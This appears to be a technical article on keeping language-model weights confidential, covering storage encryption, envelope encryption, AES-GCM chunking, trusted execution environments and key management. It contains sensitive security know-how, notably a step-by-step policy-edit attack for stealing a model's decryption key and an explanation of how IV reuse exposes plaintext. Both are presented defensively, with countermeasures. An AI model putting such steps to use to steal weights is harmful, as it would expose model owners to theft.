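# Encrypted model weights: storage, key release and loading onto inference accelerators

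## The route from storage to accelerator, and who might read the weights on it

The weights of a language model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model on their own hardware, outside the developer's control. A developer who wants to keep a model private therefore encrypts the weights before storing them. The chips that run the model need the unencrypted numbers for their arithmetic, so software has to decrypt the weights somewhere between storage and the chip. After that, their secrecy depends on the hardware and on the people who administer it.

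A checkpoint is the file or set of files that holds the weights. Plaintext is data that anyone can read, and ciphertext is data that nobody can read without the key. Inference is running a finished model to get an answer. The processors that do this work are called accelerators. They are usually GPUs, and several of them sit together in one server, or node. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and decides who may decrypt them, while the infrastructure operator runs the servers, storage and network that serve the model. The operator is often a cloud company, but it can also be the customer. For example, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, publishes a design in which a developer delivers its encrypted model to machines that the customer controls. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, adds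 a third party, the data owner, who sends in the prompts and wants neither of the other two to read them. A system can keep the prompts secret without keeping the weights secret, and vice versa.

The numbers all use one example, a model with 671 billion weights at one byte each. Its checkpoint takes up 671 GB, and one node with eight GPUs serves it, each GPU holding about 84 GB. The size matches DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in an eight-bit format and runs on eight H200 GPUs, according to *DeepSeek V3*, a page of launch instructions from vLLM, a widely used inference program. Eight H100s, with 80 GB each, would be too small at 640 GB in total. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the example assumes an owner who wants to keep the weights private.

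### The stages in order

1. Finished checkpoint. Training ends and leaves 671 GB of plaintext on the model owner's own storage.
2. Encrypted object. The owner encrypts the checkpoint and uploads the ciphertext to object storage, a cloud service for large files. The key usually travels with it in encrypted form, under a second key (envelope encryption).
3. Key request. A node that needs the model asks a key management service (KMS) for the key. The KMS holds keys and uses them for callers whom its policy allows. In stricter designs the node must first send signed evidence of the software it is running (attestation).
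4. Download. The node fetches the ciphertext. Over a network link of 100 gigabits per second, 671 GB takes about 54 seconds.
5. Decryption. Software on the node applies the key and turns the ciphertext into plaintext, normally piece by piece.
6. Host memory. The plaintext waits in the main memory of the node, the memory that belongs to its CPU.
7. Bus transfer. The node copies 84 GB to each GPU across the bus that connects CPU and GPU, in some configurations under a fresh layer of encryption.
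8. GPU memory. The weights stay in the memory packaged with each GPU for as long as the model is in service.
9. Eviction. The node drops the model to make room for another one. Dropping a model need not erase it, and copies may survive in memory or on a local disk.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes much the same route for its own design, where the node fetches the model as ciphertext and decrypts it only after the key release. The order can vary, and a node can download the model before requesting the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe accelerators that would obtain the key themselves. The CPU would then pass on ciphertext it cannot read, and the plaintext would never enter host memory.

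The weights also spend different lengths of time at each stage. A piece of the checkpoint may spend a few seconds in host memory and on the bus, whereas the copy in GPU memory can stay there for weeks. The finished checkpoint may last longer still if nobody deletes it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners to destroy the unencrypted original once the encrypted copy is in place, because an attacker would otherwise target the original and ignore the rest of the route.

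### At rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects data on a storage medium, here the encrypted object and any ciphertext that a node keeps on its disk. Encryption in transit protects data moving between two machines or two chips, here during the download and, in some configurations, the bus transfer. Protection in use covers data while a processor is working on it. NVIDIA notes in a post on its H100 GPUs that until recently only the first two were available, which left data in use vulnerable. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that on an ordinary server, models sit in memory as plaintext, where the system's administrators can access them.

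The trouble with data in use comes from the arithmetic. Each layer of a model multiplies a matrix of weights *W* by a vector of inputs *x*, so that every output is a sum of products:

*y*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *W*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ

If a weight is 0.5 and its input is 2, the product is 1. After ordinary encryption, the byte that held 0.5 could hold any of 256 values with equal probability, so multiplying it by 2 gives a number unrelated to the correct product.

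Homomorphic encryption is the exception, a family of schemes in which a computer can add and multiply ciphertexts and get a ciphertext of the correct result without ever holding the key. Recent work on language models mostly uses the CKKS scheme, which gives approximate results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet mature enough for inference at the necessary scale and speed. It has since become much faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running a model of 8 billion weights over an encrypted input of 128 tokens (word fragments) in 366 seconds on one H100. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a similar task, and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. Without encryption, the same work takes about 2 trillion operations,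 which one H100 finishes in milliseconds.

Those timings cover only reading the prompt. Writing an answer is slower, because the model has to run again for each new token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole loop under encryption, so the server chooses each token without learning which one it chose. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, took 544 seconds per token on one H100, after 4,630 seconds for the prompt. Most of the time goes into bootstrapping, an operation that refreshes a ciphertext when it has reached its limit of multiplications. From the number of bootstraps, Kanpak and Unat derive a lower bound of 1,569 seconds (26 minutes) per token for the 8-billion-weight Llama-3-8B. They count 15,668 bootstraps per token for Llama-3-70B, which would take about 96 minutes at their measured 0.368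 seconds each. DeepSeek-V3, the running example, is nearly ten times larger than Llama-3-70B. Without encryption, it saves work by using only 37 billion of its weights for each token, but a server that must not learn which weights those are would probably have to compute with all of them.

Even a much faster version would protect the client's prompt rather than the weights, which the server holds in plaintext in Kanpak and Unat's threat model. If the weights were encrypted too, the large matrix products would require multiplying ciphertext by ciphertext, whereas current systems mostly multiply ciphertext by plaintext. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), multiplying two ciphertexts has substantially higher overhead and usually needs further steps to return the result to a compact form. Memory is also a constraint. *Cerium* (2025),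 a system for encrypted inference on several GPUs, treats Llama-3-8B as a terabyte-scale workload, though its weights would fill only 8 GB at one byte each. The answers would also be encrypted, so the key holder would have to decrypt each one. For a 671 GB model, the accelerator therefore needs plaintext weights, and the practical question is who else can access them.

### Trusted execution environments and confidential virtual machines

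Cloud operators rarely give a customer a bare server. They run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read all the memory it allocates to the virtual machines, and so can an administrator who controls the hypervisor.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that ability in hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE. Nothing outside it, including the host operating system's kernel, can read its memory. Breakpoints, traces and other debugging tools do not work on it. It can also produce a signed proof of the code it is running, which is the attestation that a key service may request. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE, for example with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX technology. The CPU encrypts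 the machine's data when writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, so a hypervisor that reads those chips gets ciphertext.

Since the accelerator is a separate device, a CVM on the CPU protects only part of the route on the node. Some GPUs have their own confidential mode, which blocks the host from accessing GPU memory. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA's version needs a CVM on the CPU. Other accelerators lack full support for confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a workaround in which a small trusted program on a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, while everything else on the server stays outside that machine. Anthropic still relies on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building.

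A TEE computes on plaintext, unlike homomorphic encryption, and this is why it can run a large model at a usable speed. A reader could confuse the two when NVIDIA writes that models remain "cryptographically protected throughout the entire lifecycle of execution". A TEE protects the plaintext from everyone outside it but not from the software inside, so a flaw in the inference program can expose the weights even if the CVM is sound. The designers do not claim that a TEE is impossible to break. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make reading the memory during execution not "economically or logically viable" for an attacker.

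### Who might read the weights

Four kinds of people could try. The table shows where each of them stands on an ordinary node, with no TEE.

| Party | Stages within reach | What they find there |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Encrypted object and download; after a break-in on the node, every stage from decryption to eviction | Ciphertext at first, plaintext once they have administrator rights on the node |
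| Operator's administrator | Every stage from the encrypted object to eviction; the key request too if the operator runs the KMS | Ciphertext in storage, plaintext on the node, possibly the use of the key |
| Model owner's own staff | Finished checkpoint and key request | The original plaintext, or the authority to have the KMS decrypt a copy |
| Someone with physical access | Host memory, bus transfer, GPU memory, and disks or memory after eviction | Plaintext in the chips and on the wires between them |

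The distinction between the first two rows soon disappears, because an intruder who gains full control of a node can do whatever its administrator can do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore assume an attacker who controls every machine and network outside the TEE, whether through a cyberattack or as an insider. TEEs exist mainly to protect against this kind of attacker. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator may launch the machine, power it off or cut its network, but should not be able to see the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory.

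A TEE helps much less against the model owner's own staff. NVIDIA does not claim protection against a compromised key-release administrator, who can change the rule for releasing the key and so does not need to break into the machine that receives it. Staff with access to the finished checkpoint do not need the key. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that an owner may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that its staff cannot read them directly.

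NVIDIA puts physical attacks out of scope, along with side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and the like. Anthropic says encrypted memory stops some physical attacks. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights on five levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the top two levels, meant to withstand leading cyber institutions and states, require a TEE with protections against physical attack. An owner can accept NVIDIA's exclusion if they are worried only about the operator's curious administrators, but not if they fear an intelligence service that can get into the building.

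Who counts as an insider also depends on what the model developer rents. If the developer rents whole servers and runs all the software on them, NVIDIA treats the developer's own host administrators as trusted and only the infrastructure owner as an outsider. If the developer rents a CVM on someone else's host, that host's administrators are outsiders too.

The word "encrypted" is not very informative without a specific stage and a specific person who might read the weights. For example, on an ordinary server, the operator's administrator can copy the 671 GB of weights from host memory without any protection failing. If the same weights are in a CVM, the administrator can obtain them only if the hardware isolation breaks, the software inside leaks them, or the key service has released the key to a machine it should have refused. Readers can assess every other stage in the same way, by asking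 who can obtain plaintext there and what must fail first.

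## Encrypting the checkpoint

"Encrypted at rest" can refer to three different arrangements. All of them store ciphertext on the disk, but a different party holds the key in each, so they differ in what someone with a stolen password can download.

### Disk, server-side and client-side encryption

Disk encryption works underneath the file system. The operating system, or the drive itself, encrypts each block of data when writing it and decrypts it when reading it back, so every program on the running machine reads ordinary files. This protects the data if someone steals the disk. In a data centre, the infrastructure operator normally holds the key.

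With server-side encryption, the storage service receives the checkpoint as plaintext, encrypts it while writing it to disk, and decrypts it whenever an authorised caller requests it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has done this for every new upload to its object storage service, S3, since January 5, 2023, and customers cannot turn it off, according to AWS's *Default encryption FAQ*. Any unencrypted object from before that date stays unencrypted until its owner makes an encrypted copy. Google also encrypts everything it stores. It generates and manages the default keys, customers have no access to them, and several customers may share one, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption*.

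With client-side encryption, the model owner encrypts the checkpoint on its own machine and uploads only ciphertext. According to AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption*, S3 plays no part in this encryption or decryption and handles the object as it would an unencrypted one. The owner can also use server-side encryption, in which case S3 adds its own layer of encryption to the ciphertext and removes that layer at each download.

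| Arrangement | Who holds the key | What an authorised reader gets | What a stolen disk yields | What a stolen storage credential yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Usually the infrastructure operator | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Plaintext |
| Server-side encryption | The storage service, by default | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Plaintext |
| Client-side encryption | The model owner | Ciphertext, which only a key holder can decrypt | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

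S3's default server-side encryption does not protect a checkpoint from someone who has stolen credentials with permission to read it. Suppose the owner uploads the 671 GB checkpoint to an S3 bucket (a named container for stored objects) with the default settings, and a thief finds an engineer's access key on an infected laptop. When the thief requests the checkpoint, S3 checks the key, decrypts the object and sends 671 GB of plaintext, which takes about an hour and a half over a line of 1 gigabit per second. AWS tells its customers that a caller with permission accesses encrypted and unencrypted objects in the same way. The same applies to a presigned URL, a link that lets anyone who has it fetch an object for a limited time. The owner could still truthfully tell an auditor that it keeps its checkpoints encrypted at rest. When AWS changed its default, Marc Staimer, a storage consultant, told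 TechTarget that the data is still vulnerable to anyone who obtains access credentials.

S3 has two other server-side options. In the first, the owner supplies its own key and S3 does the encryption and decryption. AWS acknowledges that the key is briefly present on its servers. S3 does not keep the key, however, so a thief who has only the storage credential gets nothing. In the second, S3 uses a key in AWS's key management service (KMS). This makes little difference if AWS manages the key. In *Encryption options for S3 objects*, a developer's walkthrough on advancedweb.hu, the same download command returns such an object to anyone with ordinary access rights. If the owner manages the key, the caller also needs permission to use it, so whether the thief can read the object depends on the KMS policy.

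With all of these options, S3 handles the plaintext at every upload and download. Client-side encryption avoids this, and AWS's *Client-side and server-side encryption* says the data is never exposed to any third party, including AWS. That is true of the storage service, but many owners keep the key in the same provider's KMS, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider essentially has access to a KMS it hosts.

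### Envelope encryption

An owner who encrypts on the client side can't practically send the weights to the KMS for encryption, because these services accept only very small inputs. AWS's command reference page *encrypt* gives a limit of 4,096 bytes per request. Google's limit is 64 KiB (65,536 bytes). Encrypting 671 GB would therefore take about 164 million requests to AWS or 10 million to Google. Yandex Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, which describes a service with a 32 KB limit, explains that bulk data would overload the KMS and that every byte would have to travel there and back. The KMS operator would also receive the weights in plaintext.

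Envelope encryption solves this by sending the KMS a key instead of the data. It needs a data encryption key (DEK), which encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key (KEK), which encrypts the DEK and never leaves the KMS. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the procedure, which looks like this for a checkpoint:

1. The owner's software generates a random DEK of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
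2. It encrypts the 671 GB with the DEK on the owner's own machine.
3. It sends the DEK to the KMS. The KMS encrypts it with the KEK, which engineers call wrapping, and returns the wrapped DEK.
4. It uploads the ciphertext together with the wrapped DEK and erases the plaintext DEK.
5. Later, a node that needs the model downloads both and sends the wrapped DEK to the KMS.
6. If its policy allows, the KMS unwraps the DEK and returns it, and the node decrypts the weights itself.

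AWS KMS can combine steps 1 and 3 by generating the DEK and returning it in both plaintext and wrapped form.

The KMS therefore handles 32 bytes per load rather than 671 GB. Google Cloud recommends storing the wrapped DEK next to the ciphertext for convenience, which is safe as long as the KMS unwraps it only for authorized callers. One KEK can wrap many DEKs, so each checkpoint can have its own DEK. Google also advises owners to generate a new DEK every time they write the data and to replace the KEK regularly. Replacing the KEK does not help if the DEK has leaked, because whoever has the DEK can decrypt the file without the KMS. The owner would have to encrypt the checkpoint again under a new DEK, and the leaked DEK would still decrypt any copies of the old ciphertext.

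A wrapped DEK is a short string of bytes, and someone with write access to the storage could replace it with another. AWS's KMS therefore accepts an "encryption context", a set of labels such as "model = A, version = 3", and unwraps the DEK only if the request repeats the labels exactly. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* notes that the client stores the labels in plaintext with the object, and they can also appear in logs, so they should not include the name of an unreleased model.

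### Splitting 671 GB for AES-GCM

The usual cipher for step 2 is AES-GCM. AES on its own encrypts a block of 16 bytes, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a way of applying it to longer messages while also detecting changes. The standard is Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, published by NIST, the American standards institute. For each message the software supplies the key, the plaintext and an initialisation vector (IV), a value of usually 96 bits that must never occur twice with the same key. AES turns the IV and a running counter into a stream of random-looking bits. The software then combines the stream with the plaintext by exclusive-or (⊕), which flips a bit wherever the stream has a 1:

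ciphertext block = plaintext block ⊕ AES(key, IV, counter)

XORing the ciphertext with the same keystream restores the plaintext. Without further protection, an attacker could change weights without being able to read them, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The top bit of an eight-bit floating-point number is its sign, so flipping it would turn a weight of 0.5 into −0.5. GCM detects such changes with a tag, a checksum of up to 128 bits that nobody can compute without the key. If the tag does not match, decryption returns an error instead of the plaintext.

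The 32-bit counter limits a message to about 2³² blocks of 16 bytes. Dworkin gives the exact maximum as 2³⁹ − 256 bits, just under 64 GiB (68.7 GB). The 671 GB checkpoint therefore needs at least ten messages.

Much smaller messages are more practical. A careful loader checks the tag before using any plaintext, and the tag covers the whole message, so with 64 GiB messages the node would have to process 64 GiB before it could pass on any weights. With chunks of 64 MiB (67.1 million bytes), it can check one chunk, send it on towards the GPU and continue with the next, and several CPU cores can work on different chunks at once. If a byte is damaged, the node has to download 64 MiB again instead of 64 GiB. The example checkpoint comes to 9,999 chunks, the last about 46 MB.

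Software often picks the IV at random, so two messages under the same key can get the same IV. For *q* random 96-bit IVs, the probability of at least one repetition is about *q*²/2⁹⁷. NIST requires this probability to be at most 2⁻³², and therefore also limits each key to 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion) when IVs are random. The formula gives 2⁻³³ at that limit and less than 1 in 10²¹ for 9,999 chunks.

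| Chunk size | Chunks in 671 GB | Space for IVs and tags | Uploads of the checkpoint under one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB | 164 million | 4.6 GB | 26 |
| 64 MiB | 9,999 | 280 kB | About 430,000 |
| 64 GiB | 10 | 280 bytes | About 430 million |

The limit hardly matters with 64 MiB chunks, but with 4 KiB chunks, a training run that saved a checkpoint every hour under the same key would reach it in just over a day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about this because weights are much larger than most encrypted data, and owners may use one key for many models or encrypt the same model repeatedly. Using a new DEK for each checkpoint removes the problem.

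The alternative to random IVs is to count: chunk 0 gets IV 0, chunk 1 gets IV 1, and so on. Dworkin suggests using 32 bits of the IV to identify the device and 64 bits for the count, and the limit of 2³² messages does not apply to 96-bit IVs made in this way. However, counting is dangerous if the owner reuses the DEK. Suppose the owner encrypts version 1 of a model, fine-tunes it, and encrypts version 2 with the same DEK, counting from zero again. Every chunk of version 2 then has the same stream as its counterpart in version 1, and the stream cancels out:

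ciphertext 1 ⊕ ciphertext 2 = plaintext 1 ⊕ plaintext 2

If two versions of a checkpoint are encrypted with the same key and IV, a thief with both files can see which weights changed. If version 1 was an openly published model, the thief can recover all of version 2 without the key. Repeated IVs are also likely to expose the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which would let an attacker forge them. Dworkin calls the uniqueness of the IVs almost as important as the secrecy of the key.

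NIST is revising the standard, but the 2007 limits still apply. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops considered the 2³² limit a significant problem, and it proposes either a version with larger blocks or an approved way to derive fresh keys. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) suggests a larger-block variant called wGCM, with 192-bit IVs and up to 2⁶⁴ messages per key. NIST had not yet written a draft when it published that call in June 2026.

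The revision will also drop tags shorter than 96 bits. The chance of forging a GCM tag grows with message length, and for a 64 MiB chunk of 2²² blocks it is roughly 2²² times the chance of guessing the tag. That is 2⁻¹⁰⁶ for a 128-bit tag, but would be about 1 in 1,000 for a 32-bit tag, which the 2007 standard allows only for restricted lengths.

### Keeping the chunks in order

GCM protects each chunk separately, so a file of 9,999 chunks also needs a check on their order and number. Without the key, someone who controls the storage could swap chunks 17 and 4,000 or delete the last 500, and every remaining chunk would still have a valid tag. The model would probably produce nonsense, but the tampering could also put the secrecy of the weights at risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads the weights could let an attacker take over the program inside the TEE,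 and rearranging chunks is one way to feed that code unexpected input.

The remedy uses another input to GCM, the additional authenticated data. The tag covers this data, but GCM does not encrypt it. Dworkin mentions sequence numbers in network traffic as an example, and the same idea works for a file. The owner's software gives each chunk a short label with the identity of the checkpoint, the chunk's position and the total number of chunks:

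- Chunk 17 has the label "model A, version 3, chunk 17 of 9,999".
- When the loader reaches position 17, it builds this label itself and checks the tag against it. If the storage delivers chunk 4,000 instead, the tag does not match and the loader stops.
- If the file ends after chunk 9,499, the loader knows that 500 chunks are missing, because the authenticated total is 9,999.

Software that writes the file as a stream may not know the total number of chunks in advance. It can instead put "last chunk" in the final chunk's label, and the loader rejects any file that ends without a chunk labeled this way.

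The loader has to construct the label from expected values, not from those stored in the file. For example, an attacker could replace version 3 with a complete copy of version 2, including its wrapped DEK and labels. Every tag in that copy is valid, so the loader can detect the replacement only if it gets the expected version number from another source, such as a signed deployment configuration.

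### How model loaders package the ciphertext

Tensorizer, an open-source loader from the GPU rental company CoreWeave, can encrypt weights as it saves them and decrypt them as it loads them. It encrypts the contents of each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix) but leaves the tensors' names, shapes and number formats readable, so anyone who copies the file can work out much of the model's architecture. That may be acceptable for a standard design, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic include the architecture among the things an owner may want to keep secret.

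Another method is to put the weights in a container image, a set of file archives called layers in which most cloud software is distributed. Existing registries can store and distribute these images even when they are encrypted. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a project under development with the company Tinfoil, in which the model provider encrypts and signs the image before publishing it, and the node decrypts it only inside a TEE. Red Hat refers to the provider's "private key" for decryption, which suggests envelope encryption in which anyone can use a public key to wrap a DEK that only the holder of the matching private key can unwrap.

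A node in NVIDIA's design can either fetch the encrypted model as files or mount it as an encrypted disk. As with client-side encryption, mounting the disk protects the model from the operator, who does not hold the key. But ordinary disk encryption leaves no room for authentication tags, because each encrypted sector has to fit in the space of the original. An owner who wants to detect changes has to add a separate integrity check.

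### Signing a model

A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't hide the contents. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. DeepSeek, for example, could sign its published weights, but encrypting them would be pointless.

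AES-GCM tags detect changes to an encrypted checkpoint, but only those made by someone without the DEK. Every node that decrypts the checkpoint has this key and could use it to encrypt a modified checkpoint with valid tags. An intruder who takes over one of 50 serving nodes and can write to the storage could therefore plant altered weights for the other 49. A signature would stop this, provided the signing key stays with the owner and the nodes check the signature.

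The owner can sign the ciphertext or the plaintext. A node can check a signature on the ciphertext before it requests the key. It can check a signature on the plaintext only after decryption, but that signature stays valid when the owner re-encrypts the model under a new DEK. Neither signature prevents theft, because stolen weights run without one.

### The original that stays behind

Encrypting a file creates a second file and leaves the original in place. When the owner uploads 671 GB of ciphertext, the 671 GB of plaintext are still on the storage where training ended. There may be more copies on evaluation machines, in backups, and in earlier checkpoints from the same run. If training kept the weights at two bytes each, there is also a 1,342 GB version that is at least as useful to a thief.

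Destroying the plaintext after encryption works only if the owner finds every copy, and anyone who could read the storage before then may already have taken one. Destroying it also makes the owner dependent on the KMS, because the model is lost if the KEK is lost after the last plaintext copy is gone. The owner may therefore want to keep an offline copy, which would need as much protection as the original did. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter option, in which the owner trains and encrypts the model inside a TEE so that no plaintext exists outside it.

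### Stolen ciphertext

Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that owners can keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, with less protection than the TEE that decrypts them. They still count theft of the ciphertext as a risk, because a thief can store it until they can decrypt it, a strategy the security community calls "harvest now, decrypt later". A later break-in at the KMS, a mathematical advance against the cipher, or a quantum computer could make decryption possible.

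An attack on AES-256 looks like the least likely of these. The best known general quantum attack would reduce its 256-bit key to the equivalent of about 128 bits, which is still far too strong to break. The wrapping may be weaker, because AWS also offers RSA keys for encryption and a sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA. If the owner wrapped the DEK with an RSA key and stored the wrapped DEK next to the ciphertext, the thief would need to break only the wrapping to read all 671 GB. Wrapping the DEK with a symmetric KEK avoids this weakness.

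If the KMS is compromised, a thief with the ciphertext and the wrapped DEK can decrypt the model without breaking the encryption. This takes a single successful request to the KMS, perhaps years after the theft. The owner cannot take back the stolen file, and re-encrypting the model protects only the new copy. Replacing the KEK does not help if the KMS keeps the old one to unwrap older DEKs, as these services commonly do. The owner can prevent this attack by destroying the old KEK and every other copy of the DEK, but has to re-encrypt anything it still needs first.

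The benefit of the delay depends on the model. A commercial model loses much of its value once better ones are available, so a rival who has to wait ten years may gain very little. But a model that can help someone build a weapon could be just as dangerous ten years later.

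## Key management: who can cause a decryption

Once the owner has encrypted the checkpoint and wrapped its DEK, the people who can read the weights are the people who can get the KMS to unwrap that DEK. This group is usually larger than it appears from the KMS's settings, because a person can control a key in four ways.

### Four powers over a key

- Holding the key means having a copy of its bytes. The holder can decrypt anything encrypted with it on their own computer, without permission and without leaving a record, and nobody can take the copy back.
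- Permission to use the key means that the KMS will perform an operation with it on request. The caller never sees the key, and the owner can withdraw the permission.
- Permission to change who may use the key means being able to edit the key policy, the list of callers and conditions that the KMS checks before each operation. An editor may have no permission to use the key, but can add it.
- Running the machine that enforces the rule means controlling the KMS's hardware and software. The person who does so can bypass the policy or replace the program that checks it.

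Suppose the policy for the KEK names one caller, the account under which 50 serving nodes run. Eight engineers can install software on those nodes, and any software they install runs under that account. Three security staff can edit the policy, and two IT administrators can reset those three people's passwords. In total, 13 of the owner's staff can cause a decryption, as can some employees of the company that runs the KMS, but an auditor who reads the policy sees only the one account.

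In envelope encryption, each successful request gives the caller the DEK in plaintext, so the caller holds a key rather than only using one. A node that has loaded the model once could therefore decrypt that checkpoint at any later time, unless its software discards the DEK after use.

### From knowing the key to having permission

The serving node signs each request to the KMS with its own credential, which identifies the calling account. The KMS then checks the policy for the KEK. The account needs permission to unwrap, and the policy may add conditions, such as requiring the caller to run in a TEE. The KMS also records the call. Without a KMS, the owner would have to put the DEK on every serving node, perhaps in a configuration file, and anyone who copied the file would have the key.

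Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as replacing "knowing the key" with being authorised by the KMS's policy. A good KMS never reveals the KEK and allows only a few operations with it. The node's credential is still a secret that a thief could copy, but the owner can cancel a stolen credential and look up what the thief did with it, neither of which is possible with a stolen key.

Many KMSs keep their keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that performs the cryptographic operations itself, so the keys never enter the memory of an ordinary server. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a government guidance document, recommends an HSM for the keys that protect model weights.

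An HSM mainly limits what someone who controls the KMS server can take away. Suppose an intruder has that control for an hour, and the owner has 200 encrypted checkpoints. If the KEK is in the server's memory, the intruder can copy it and later unwrap DEKs on another machine, including those the owner wraps next month. If the KEK is in an HSM, the intruder has to send the wrapped DEKs to the device within the hour. The 200 requests would take seconds, so the HSM may not protect the existing checkpoints, but it does protect those the owner encrypts after removing the intruder. The HSM could refuse the intruder's requests only if it checked the policy itself, and in many designs a separate program does this.

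### Three places for the KMS

Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic compare three places to run the key management service (KMS). The most convenient is the KMS of the cloud provider that hosts the inference service, in the model owner's account. The owner has almost nothing to build, and some of these services can already check that a request comes from a TEE. But the provider runs the machine that enforces the rule for releasing the key, and the owner's cloud administrators can change that rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the owner therefore can't claim that the provider is unable to decrypt the weights.

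The owner can instead run a KMS on its own machine, on its premises or with another cloud company. A thief who takes over the cloud account that stores the weights then can't edit the key policy, because the policy is kept elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of policy edits, which seems too strong, because a thief could target the administrators of the owner's KMS.

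Running a KMS takes serious engineering. The nodes have to reach it over an external network such as the internet, and the owner has to protect the keys as well as a cloud provider would. The KMS must also check attestation evidence correctly, since a mistake could release the key to an attacker's machine. If the KMS goes down, no new copy of the model can load.

The last option is to keep the key inside the TEE that serves the model. The TEE generates the key and never releases it, so neither the cloud provider nor the owner's administrators can grant anyone else access to it. Instead, whoever approves the software that runs in the TEE can change the access rule.

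Storing the key is the difficult part of this design. Some TEEs based on virtual machines have no persistent storage and no way to reproduce a secret random value after a restart, so the key is lost when the machine stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that is always running, but warn of further complications. If the model is served from 50 nodes and each generates its own key, the owner needs 50 different ciphertexts, 33.6 TB in total. If the nodes share one key instead, the TEEs have to pass it to one another, and each must verify the recipient before sending it.

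### The policy-edit attack

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of an attack on a model whose owner uses AWS for both storage and keys. Applied to the 671 GB checkpoint, it could go like this:

1. A thief takes over the account of one of the owner's AWS administrators, for example with a phishing email.
2. The thief searches the storage, finds the ciphertext and its wrapped DEK, and identifies the KEK.
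3. The thief asks the KMS to unwrap the DEK. The KMS refuses, because the policy permits only the serving nodes in their TEEs.
4. The thief adds their own account to the policy, which an administrator has permission to do.
5. The thief repeats the request and receives the 32-byte DEK.
6. The thief downloads the ciphertext, decrypts it on their own machine and changes the policy back.

Steps 3 to 5 might take a minute, which is enough time if the thief already has copies of the ciphertext and the wrapped DEK.

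A thief who can edit the KMS policy can decrypt the weights without breaking the cipher or extracting the KEK from the HSM, because the KMS correctly applies the edited policy. Requiring the caller to run in a TEE doesn't prevent this, since that requirement is part of the policy the thief edits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore count anyone who can edit the policy among those who can decrypt the weights.

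### What each countermeasure stops

With two-person approval, an edit takes effect only when a second person confirms it, so a thief with one account cannot get past step 4. The rule has to cover every way of making the edit. RAND (2024) requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code and warns against bypasses such as a "force submit" option. At the fourth of its five security levels, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles weights takes effect. Otherwise, a thief who controls several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight. An owner could impose the same delay on changes to key policies.

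Approval normally depends on a program that counts the approvals, and whoever runs the program can get around it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also allow for split knowledge, in which no single person has the whole key. For example, the owner can choose a random 256-bit share *A* and compute a second share from the key *K*:

*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*

One custodian keeps *A* and another keeps *B*. Either share alone is compatible with all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so it reveals nothing about the key *K*, but combining them as *A* ⊕ *B* recovers it. However, the machine that combines the shares holds the whole key while using it. Both custodians also have to take part each time, which is practical for restoring a backup but not for 50 automatic loads.

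Keeping the ciphertext and the KEK in separate accounts puts them under different administrators. A thief who takes over the storage account gets the ciphertext but can't edit the key policy, and a thief who takes over the key account has no ciphertext to decrypt. The separation fails if one senior administrator controls both accounts, or if the same engineer signs in to both from one laptop.

Some cloud companies also let customers keep the KEK in an external key manager. The cloud's KMS forwards each request there, and the customer can refuse it. This protects against the policy edit only if the external manager applies its own rule. If it approves whatever the cloud's KMS forwards, the thief's request at step 5 still succeeds.

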